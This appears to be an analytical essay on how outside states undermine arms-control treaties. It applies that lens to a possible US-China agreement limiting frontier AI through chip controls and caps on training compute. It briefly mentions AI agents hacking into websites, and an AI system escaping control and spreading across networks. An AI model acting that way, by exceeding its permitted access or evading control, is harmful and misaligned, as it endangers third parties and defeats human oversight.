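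China was far below the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, however. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports SIPRI estimates that China had deployed only 34 of its roughly 620 warheads in January 2026. American officials expect it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. At that pace, its total stockpile, including warheads in storage, would reach 1,550 in about 2036, whereas a party to New START could leave with three months' notice. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) cites an estimate by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis that China would also be unlikely to exceed 700 launchers even if it loaded all the ones it has.

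DiNanno argues that the forces allowed under a limit may be enough to deter Russia but not Russia and China together. Similarly, in the model of graded effort, a uniform cap suited the middle state least. The argument can apply even if China doesn't match the United States, but it requires American planners to believe that they must be ready to fight both countries at once. That belief depends on their choice of strategy as well as on facts about China.

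DiNanno also claimed that China took advantage of American and Russian restraint to expand. The timing fits this claim poorly, because New START took effect in 2011 and China's stockpile began to grow quickly only after 2020. New silos take years to plan, so some of the decisions must have come earlier, but American missile defences explain those decisions at least as well as the two states' restraint does.

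The treaty also ended for reasons unrelated to China. DiNanno himself complained about Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. Inspections had stopped, and Dumbacher wrote in *Nukes Without Limits* that Russia's conduct, including the invasion of Ukraine, contributed directly to the treaty's end. Trump's position was inconsistent. In January he told *The New York Times* that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese, but a month later his officials said such a deal no longer made sense.

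The limits seem to have held for a while after the treaty ended. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in February that Russia would respect them as long as the United States did, and Черненко reported that Russia was still doing so in August. If China's build-up had made the caps intolerable, one might have expected the United States to start loading more warheads at once, but DiNanno said only that it could do so.

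In efforts to replace the treaty, states have made their restraint conditional on what others do. China says that the United States and Russia must cut their far larger arsenals first. Russia wants any wider agreement to include Britain and France, which have been reluctant because their arsenals are small. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News on 19 November 2026, before meeting Xi and Putin in Shenzhen, that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads. China has not confirmed this. Such a cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times China's total but far below the roughly 4,400 that Russia has in service or in storage. The United States would therefore want Russia to cut too, and Russia would bring up Britain and France.

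The three presidents agreed to hold a dialogue about reducing nuclear risks but set no limits. In December Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations in any format. He proposed that all five countries freeze their forces at their present size. A freeze would address Russia's point about Britain and France but lock in the lead that China objects to.

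### Mines on Russia's borders

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines, and by 2024 more than 165 states belonged to it. Russia, which has the world's largest stockpile, never joined, and neither did China or the United States. Russia's neighbours joined anyway (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026). Lithuania ratified in 2003, and Estonia, Latvia, Ukraine, Finland and Poland followed over the next decade.

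In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic states were out by the end of the year, and the other two left early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. In its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland warned that hostile countries could exploit the "military asymmetry" created by its restraint. An outsider's weapons plainly mattered to the states that left.

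Yet Russia had been an outsider with a huge stockpile throughout. The situation changed when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and both armies used mines on a large scale. The convention's rules also encouraged an early exit. A state can leave with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. This rule prevents Ukraine from leaving, so it has tried to suspend the convention instead, on doubtful legal grounds. Its neighbours could see that if they waited for an attack, it would be too late to withdraw.

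Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, stayed in the treaty. Its border with Russia is shorter than Finland's and lies in the far north, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that Russia's conduct as an outsider did not make every neighbour leave. The departures did not release the other members either. About 160 states remain, because mines in Poland don't affect whether Peru is better off without them.

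### The limits that held

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles for most of the period after 1972, under agreements that did not include China, Britain or France. An interim agreement in 1972 froze the number of launchers. The two countries signed a second agreement in 1979, which the United States never ratified. Both broadly observed it until 1986, when Reagan abandoned it, citing Soviet violations. START I then capped each side at 6,000 warheads from 1994 to 2009.

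The outsiders did threaten the Soviet Union directly. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and British and French missiles were aimed at the Soviet Union. In 1972 Soviet negotiators declared that if America's allies built more missile submarines than they had or were already building, the Soviet Union could add the same number. This condition would have been an escalator clause like Article 21, but the United States rejected it and the Soviet Union signed the agreement anyway.

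The Soviet Union raised the issue again in the talks that led to the INF Treaty. In late 1982 its leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce his missiles in Europe to the 162 that Britain and France had. The Americans refused to count their allies' missiles, and the talks collapsed the next year. Mikhail Gorbachev later dropped the demand, and the 1987 treaty did not limit British or French forces, though neither country had disarmed in the meantime. Their missiles had seemed to block a deal in 1983 but no longer did four years later because the new Soviet leader had different priorities, which suggests that the earlier condition was partly a bargaining position.

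The size of the superpowers' arsenals also helped the limits last. In 1980 China had a couple of hundred warheads, while the two superpowers had more than 20,000 each. They could keep an agreement between themselves and still have far more weapons than they needed against anyone else. A Chinese arsenal of 600 would have mattered little then, but it is much larger relative to a cap of 1,550. Deep cuts by two leading states can therefore make the next state more important even if that state does nothing.

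### The bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Some of their enemies, especially Israel's Arab neighbours and Iran, were members.

No member left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in response to the 1998 nuclear tests by India and Pakistan, which had never joined it. Only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years. It did so in 2003 and blamed the United States, which is a party to the treaty. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

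Counting formal exits understates the effect of outsiders, because a state can also delay ratifying a treaty or violate it without leaving. Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981, after making peace with Israel. Iraq joined in 1969 and later ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel's bomb was probably one of Iraq's motives, alongside its war with Iran and Saddam Hussein's ambition to lead the Arab world.

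The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have survived because few of its members could have built a bomb if they had left. Most also had other reasons not to build one, such as American protection or the fear of sanctions. A government that has given up little by joining is unlikely to leave because a rival refuses to join.

### Does the pattern hold?

All four treaties that states left or let lapse because of an alleged outside danger fit the expected pattern, at least loosely. The pattern should also hold for treaties that lasted and for outsiders that were neither strong nor threatening. Two more agreements show how it can fail.

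The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere 14 months after the three signed, and continued such tests until 1980. China was hostile to both superpowers, and either could have left the treaty with three months' notice, but neither did. They could still test underground, so resuming tests in the atmosphere would have done little to protect them from China.

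The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across the continent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were never parties. After they joined NATO in 2004, Russia complained that the alliance could station unlimited forces on their territory. It suspended the treaty in 2007, citing both this and American plans for missile defences in Europe. The three states' own armies were too small to approach any limit or threaten Russia, so if the states mattered, it was as places where a party could put its own weapons.

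| Agreement | Outsiders | Near or over the limit? | Direct threat to a party? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty | France, Italy | Yes, in submarines | Slight | A party, Japan, refused to renew it |
| ABM Treaty | North Korea, Iran | No | Forecast | The United States left |
| INF Treaty | China | Over it | Yes | Ended after a Russian violation |
| New START | China, Britain, France | No | Yes | Expired |
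| Landmine ban | Russia | Over it | Yes | Five neighbours left, Norway stayed |
| US–Soviet missile limits | China, Britain, France | No | Yes | Mostly held |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Israel, India, Pakistan | Over it | Yes | Held, with some cheating |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | France, China | Over it | Yes | Held |
| Conventional forces in Europe | The Baltic states | No | No | Russia suspended it, then left |

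How close an outsider is to the limit is a poor guide to whether an agreement will survive. Of the five agreements with outsiders near or over the limit, two lost members because of it, and the London treaty ended for another reason. Three of the four agreements with outsiders well below the limit collapsed. The presence of a direct threat is no better a guide, because there was one in nearly every case, including the three agreements that held.

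It is more useful to sort the cases by whether the agreement forbade the weapon that a party wanted to use against the outsider. The ABM Treaty forbade defences against North Korean missiles, the landmine ban forbade mines against a Russian invasion, and the INF Treaty kept American missiles out of Asia. By contrast, the Limited Test Ban took away nothing that either superpower needed against China, and the early missile limits left both with more than enough missiles. This would explain why it matters so little how close the outsider is to the limit, since the party might want to respond with a different weapon.

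But it is easy to find a rule that fits nine cases after learning how they ended. The rule fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty badly, because an Egyptian bomb would have been the obvious response to an Israeli one, yet Egypt stayed in the treaty. To account for this, the rule needs a second condition, that leaving must be worth the lost protection or the sanctions that would follow. With two conditions and so few cases, some rule was likely to fit.

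### What would settle it

Nine famous treaties are not a fair sample. Historians pay more attention to agreements that collapsed than to ones that quietly succeeded. More importantly, outsiders may do most of their damage by preventing agreements from forming, and a list of treaties leaves those cases out. In 2020, for example, the first Trump administration tried and failed to bring China into talks on nuclear weapons. If outsiders mainly prevent agreements, the treaties that exist will be the ones that outsiders threatened least.

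The cases aren't independent either. The United States left or let lapse three of the agreements in the table, all under Republican presidents and two of them under Trump. That record might reflect the influence of outsiders or the Republican Party's dislike of arms control. China is also an outsider in four of the nine cases, so its rise affects several of them at once.

So few cases would be misleading even if the sample were perfect. Suppose that pressure from an outsider doubles an agreement's chance of failing, from 30% to 60%, and that a researcher compares four agreements under pressure with four others. About 29% of the time, the four under pressure would fail no more often than the others. If outsiders made no difference and every agreement had a 45% chance of failing, the four under pressure would still fail more often 36% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, the researcher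 would need about 42 agreements in each group to detect the doubling. There may not be that many comparable arms control agreements.

A better study would start from every agreement to limit weapons and every failed attempt to negotiate one, and follow each year by year. It would measure an outsider's strength using the forecasts that governments had at the time, because the United States left the ABM Treaty over a missile that had been forecast but didn't exist. The researchers judging how much pressure an agreement was under should not know how it ended. Secret records would help establish motives, though most will stay closed for decades. For example, if American officials discussed China at length in private in 2018 while blaming only Russia in public, the INF Treaty would belong more clearly among the agreements that an outsider helped to break.

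Reversals could provide more evidence, and sooner. If the war in Ukraine ends, the threat from Russia recedes, and the five countries that left the landmine ban rejoin it, that would be strong evidence that their exit depended on Russia. If they stay out, the evidence would be less clear, because armies that have bought mines and planned around them may not want to give them up. If China stopped adding warheads and the United States still refused to limit its own, DiNanno's explanation for the end of New START would look much weaker.

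## Which states form the chain in AI, and can the next one be held back?

No treaty limits frontier AI, so there is no record of outsiders breaking AI agreements. The evidence has to come from what governments say about one another's AI and from how far the next country is behind the two leading ones.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

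The new AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, set it up and held a first session during their consultations of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but the talks left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving out chips presumably made agreement easier, but they are China's main grievance, and He and Bessent are well placed to trade looser chip controls for a Chinese limit on AI. The link to trade also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, since the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

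When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments announced a November session and the incident channel; Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives China's wording. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported Bessent as saying that future discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

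EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the session was still only expected on 17 November, and that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash.

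Two days later, Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen. Their understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Both governments put the 2024 understanding in writing, but VOA reports that no written statement from Shenzhen contains the new one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

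None of this limits what either country may train. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president more room to approve talks.

### Who depends on whom

A link is *stated* if a government has publicly made its restraint depend on another state's conduct, and *inferred* if the government's grievances or actions suggest such a condition but it hasn't said so. *Not found* means that neither kind of evidence has come to light, though the link may still exist.

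| State | What its leaders say they fear or want to avoid | Is its restraint on AI linked to another state? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Falling behind China | To China: stated |
| China | American limits on its technology | To the United States: inferred. To India: not found |
| India | Relying on foreign technology | Not found |
| Russia | Relying on foreign AI | Not found |
| France | Becoming a customer of American or Chinese companies | Not found |
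| Britain | Only using AI that others make | Not found |
| Gulf states | Less explicit, but they need American chips | To the United States: inferred |

Trump has said that he won't accept rules that put the United States behind China, but not that he would stop if China did. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that on 20 November Trump suggested no other country was close to the two leading countries. He also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and Chinese restraint would do nothing to meet that condition.

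Bessent's reasoning also weakens the link. He told CNBC that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. Those copies would remain available if China halted development, so on Bessent's argument the United States would have a reason to continue even if China stopped.

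China's link to the United States is only inferred, because Beijing has published no condition for restraint. The Los Angeles Times reported that when Amodei called for a slower pace, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models, and China's commerce ministry responded that the United States wanted a monopoly. Some Chinese officials do take the shared danger seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

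Beijing might also fear what the United States would do with a decisive lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that foreign governments could come to believe that powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival. They might then consider a preventive attack, even if it is technically impossible for AI to give the United States that power. The paper finds two difficulties with how Washington could reassure them. Breaking a promise that would do the United States serious harm today may do it little harm once AI has made it far stronger, and a government's intentions can change with its personnel. Both difficulties would also apply to a Chinese promise.

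They think that reassurance is more feasible if rivals are unsure about American abilities and intentions, because even a modest increase in confidence might then be enough to prevent war. But they discuss promises not to use a lead, and China might demand that the United States not gain one.

**No public evidence shows that China's restraint on AI depends on India's.** The Chinese statements about the dialogue mention only the United States. Xi offered India help at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, where he proposed a shared open-source AI community and cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran. China has also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, Asia Times (2026) reported. A government would be unlikely to offer such help to a country whose AI programme it feared. Beijing has protested against Japanese and Dutch limits on chipmaking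 equipment, but that complaint is about China's own supplies. The nuclear link from India to China could still extend to AI, for instance if AI helped Indian forces find Chinese missiles, but nobody has shown that Chinese planners expect this.

The other governments talk mostly about dependence on foreign AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in August 2025 that India should have its own AI, operating systems and cybersecurity. In November 2025 Putin called critical dependence on foreign AI unacceptable for Russia. That same month President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe did not want to be a client of American or Chinese suppliers. Britain announced a plan in January 2025 to make AI and not just use what others make, although its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

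These fears give a state a reason to build AI regardless of what the leaders do. If the United States and China paused, France would be no less dependent on foreign models and might see a good moment to catch up. None of the four governments is known to have offered to limit its own AI in return for another's restraint.

The Gulf states are a different case because their suppliers can set conditions. In 2024 G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a deal with Microsoft. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Washington would therefore have strong leverage if it asked either country to stay below a cap.

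Companies make conditional promises too. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was developing. Semafor reported that the new version dropped that pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. If every developer adopted this rule, at most one could be required to pause at any time, and none would be if the leaders were close together. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that in September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers coordinate on safety standards, and that Altman and Elon Musk backed his broader call for caution. Such coordination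 would make each company's restraint depend on what the others do, as it does among rival states.

### How far behind is the next country?

Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot", while the Los Angeles Times noted that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Models that trail on average across many tests can still be nearly equal on some tasks.

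In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at about three months. This is shorter than the Chinese lag partly because American companies such as Meta have also released strong models. Both averages may have changed since, and neither is a forecast of what would happen if the leaders stopped.

It is harder to say which model from a third country is best, but a strong candidate in January 2026 was K-EXAONE, from the South Korean company LG. It scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the leading American models scored about 50 and the best Chinese ones scored in the low 40s. All these models are now old, and index points don't convert neatly into months, but by this measure South Korea was further behind China than China was behind the United States.

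Computing power is even more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance in its data, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. The data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and China's share in particular may be wrong because Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own.

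They also found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. If the United States stopped adding chips and a state with 1% of the total kept doubling at that rate, it would match the American 75% after just over six doublings, or about four years and eight months. All the other countries together, starting from 10%, would need a little over two years.

### Reaching a cap

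However, an outsider needs only enough chips for one large training run, not a stock as large as America's. The table shows how long a run would take if each chip were as fast as an Nvidia H100 and trained at a third of its rated speed, a plausible rate in practice.

| Cap on a single run (FLOP) | 3,000 chips | 30,000 chips | 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 12 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 4 months | 12 days | 1 day |
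| 10²⁶ | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

The French company Mistral used 3,000 chips of about this speed to train the large model it released in December 2025. By late 2025 India's government had arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips, though these were spread among several providers and many were slower. The 35,000 chips licensed to each of the two Gulf companies are newer. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, either company could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That would take either company nearly seven months with all of these chips running full-time.

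Several third countries have, or may soon have, enough hardware to reach a low cap on training compute within weeks or months. A low cap, like the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, keeps members further from danger but makes it easier for outsiders to overtake them. A state with 30,000 chips would need three years to reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

A team with worse data or methods than the leaders will build a worse model with the same amount of computation, as seems to be true of many teams outside the two leading countries. Scher and colleagues' estimate that others would take a couple of years to catch up is therefore plausible, though uncertain, for a state that has to develop its own methods. The estimate could be too long for a state that starts from a model someone else has published.

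### Cutting the link with chips

Barnett thinks governments could track new advanced AI chips much more easily than those already sold, because so few factories make them. He thinks a simpler way of making chips is unlikely to emerge soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

The United States is trying to organise this advantage. On 15 November it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains with nine partners, including India, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported. Taiwan and the Netherlands, the key chip suppliers, were not among them. The declaration gathers several possible outsiders into a group that depends on American technology. However, it contains no promise to limit AI, and Trump rejected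 global regulation four days later.

A day after the signing, the Commerce Department tightened controls on exports to several countries and on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The remote access rule matters because a company that rents computing power abroad doesn't have to smuggle chips. A similar rule under a core agreement could stop members from renting their data centres to outsiders.

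These controls work least well against China. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence. Bessent said they were ordering few H200s because they wanted to build their own chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He thought China was "probably many years behind". In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 of them that year and deliver most or all within China. Chinese commentators argue that further curbs will only speed up self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times.

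If they are right, controls that now hold third states back could later make China a second supplier. The United States could then no longer cut off the Gulf or India on its own, and a US-China agreement would need China to refuse sales too. China's cooperation already matters for Russia, which Western sanctions bar from buying advanced chips and which gets much of its electronics through China and Hong Kong. If the United States and China agreed on a cap, the United States might therefore be best placed to hold back its partners, and China to hold back Russia. Neither government has promised to do so.

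### What could bring outsiders closer

A third state can save years by downloading an open model. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models come to around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The state could start from weights a few months behind the frontier and use its chips to improve them instead of repeating the original training. Improving a model can take much less compute than training one from scratch, though nobody has shown that it would get a weak programme past a cap.

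This gives the two leaders some control over how quickly outsiders approach the cap. If American and Chinese companies kept publishing weights up to the cap, every outsider would start close to it. Banning publication of the strongest permitted models would keep outsiders further away, but would conflict with Xi's policy. He has told developing countries to use open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reported. Those countries might well see such a ban as another form of export control.

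Smuggling makes national chip totals unreliable. American investigators are examining whether an executive linked to Megaspeed International smuggled advanced chips, according to Mint. Smuggled chips also lack the formal records inspectors would use to find them, so a few thousand might matter more than a much larger number in declared data centres.

Better techniques would reduce the number of chips that have to be in one place. Barnett discusses distributed training, which links separate clusters over a network, so an outsider could keep each cluster below the size that inspectors look for. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Running a model for longer can also improve its answers, and a cap on training compute doesn't count that extra computation. Researchers who move abroad could take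 knowledge of these methods with them.

Whether the next state can be held back for months or years depends mostly on whether the agreement stops members from releasing model weights and selling chips. If weights remained public and chip sales continued, India or a Gulf state could plausibly approach a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations in months. If members stopped both, a state with few chips would probably need several years to approach a cap near the size of today's largest training runs, though chips it already owned or smuggled in would shorten that. These are rough estimates, and all of them would be shorter if training methods improved as fast as the highest forecasts suggest. They also don't apply to China if the United States acted alone, since China is only months behind.

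### Beside the nuclear chain

Public evidence suggests that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has two main rivals, the United States and China, surrounded by countries that depend on them. India may worry about Chinese AI, but there is no sign that China worries about India's. In the yes-or-no model, this would mean that China (B) loses nothing when India (C) builds, so the United States (A) and China can keep a deal whatever India does. On relative loss alone, a US-China pact on AI should therefore be less vulnerable to third states than a nuclear one. This could change if a third state narrowed the gap with the leaders, or if military uses of AI made Indian systems dangerous to Chinese forces.

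The conditions for restraint between the US and China may be harder to meet for AI than for nuclear weapons. If AI could bring a decisive advantage, as Patell and Guest suggest foreign governments might fear, each side would have to trust the other's future intentions as well as its present conduct. Each would also have to watch companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

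A breach may be harder to detect in AI than in nuclear testing. Seismic stations can pick up a nuclear explosion, but a data centre carrying out a forbidden training run may look like an ordinary one from outside. A large cluster is hard to hide completely because it needs buildings and a great deal of electricity. Later steps, such as copying or running a finished model, are much harder to see.

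Breaches of the Shenzhen understanding would be even harder to see. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves every recommendation without thinking may look the same as one who considers each. A harmless accident might also look like a hostile act. After OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The incident channel could help them do so even if it never led to a limit on AI.

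A weak state's AI could matter to China even if that state were no rival. A Pakistani nuclear bomb mainly threatens the countries Pakistan might attack, but an AI system that escaped control could spread across networks and harm countries that have no quarrel with its builder. A published model could also help criminals anywhere.

How much danger a state a year behind the leaders adds depends on what the leaders are doing. While the United States and China race, that state mostly builds things they have already built, and a new danger is more likely to come from their laboratories. If a cap held the leaders back, the same state could become the first to build a more dangerous system. Restraining the leaders would therefore make the outsider more important, as deep cuts in American and Russian arsenals would make China's arsenal more important.

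### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a precise condition for restraint from either leader. Beijing, for example, could state whether it wants American restraint, looser chip controls or both. The United States could then test the answer by offering to sell China more chips in return for inspections of China's largest data centres, though China might refuse only because it feared spying.

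A third-country link would show up in negotiations. China might ask for a right to exceed a cap if India did, or demand that any agreement cover American allies, as the Soviet Union did over British and French missiles. If Chinese negotiators accepted a cap without mentioning India, that would be strong evidence against a link to India. Records of the sessions that He and Bessent lead would help, but governments seldom publish such records quickly.

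Researchers could measure the gap to the next state more directly by testing the best model from each country on the same private tasks every few months and recording whether its developers trained it from scratch or started from foreign weights. A country whose models fell further behind when American and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights would be easier to hold back than its current scores suggest. If its models kept pace, holding it back would depend mostly on chip controls. A regular count of AI chips by country, including rented ones, would show how long those controls could delay it.
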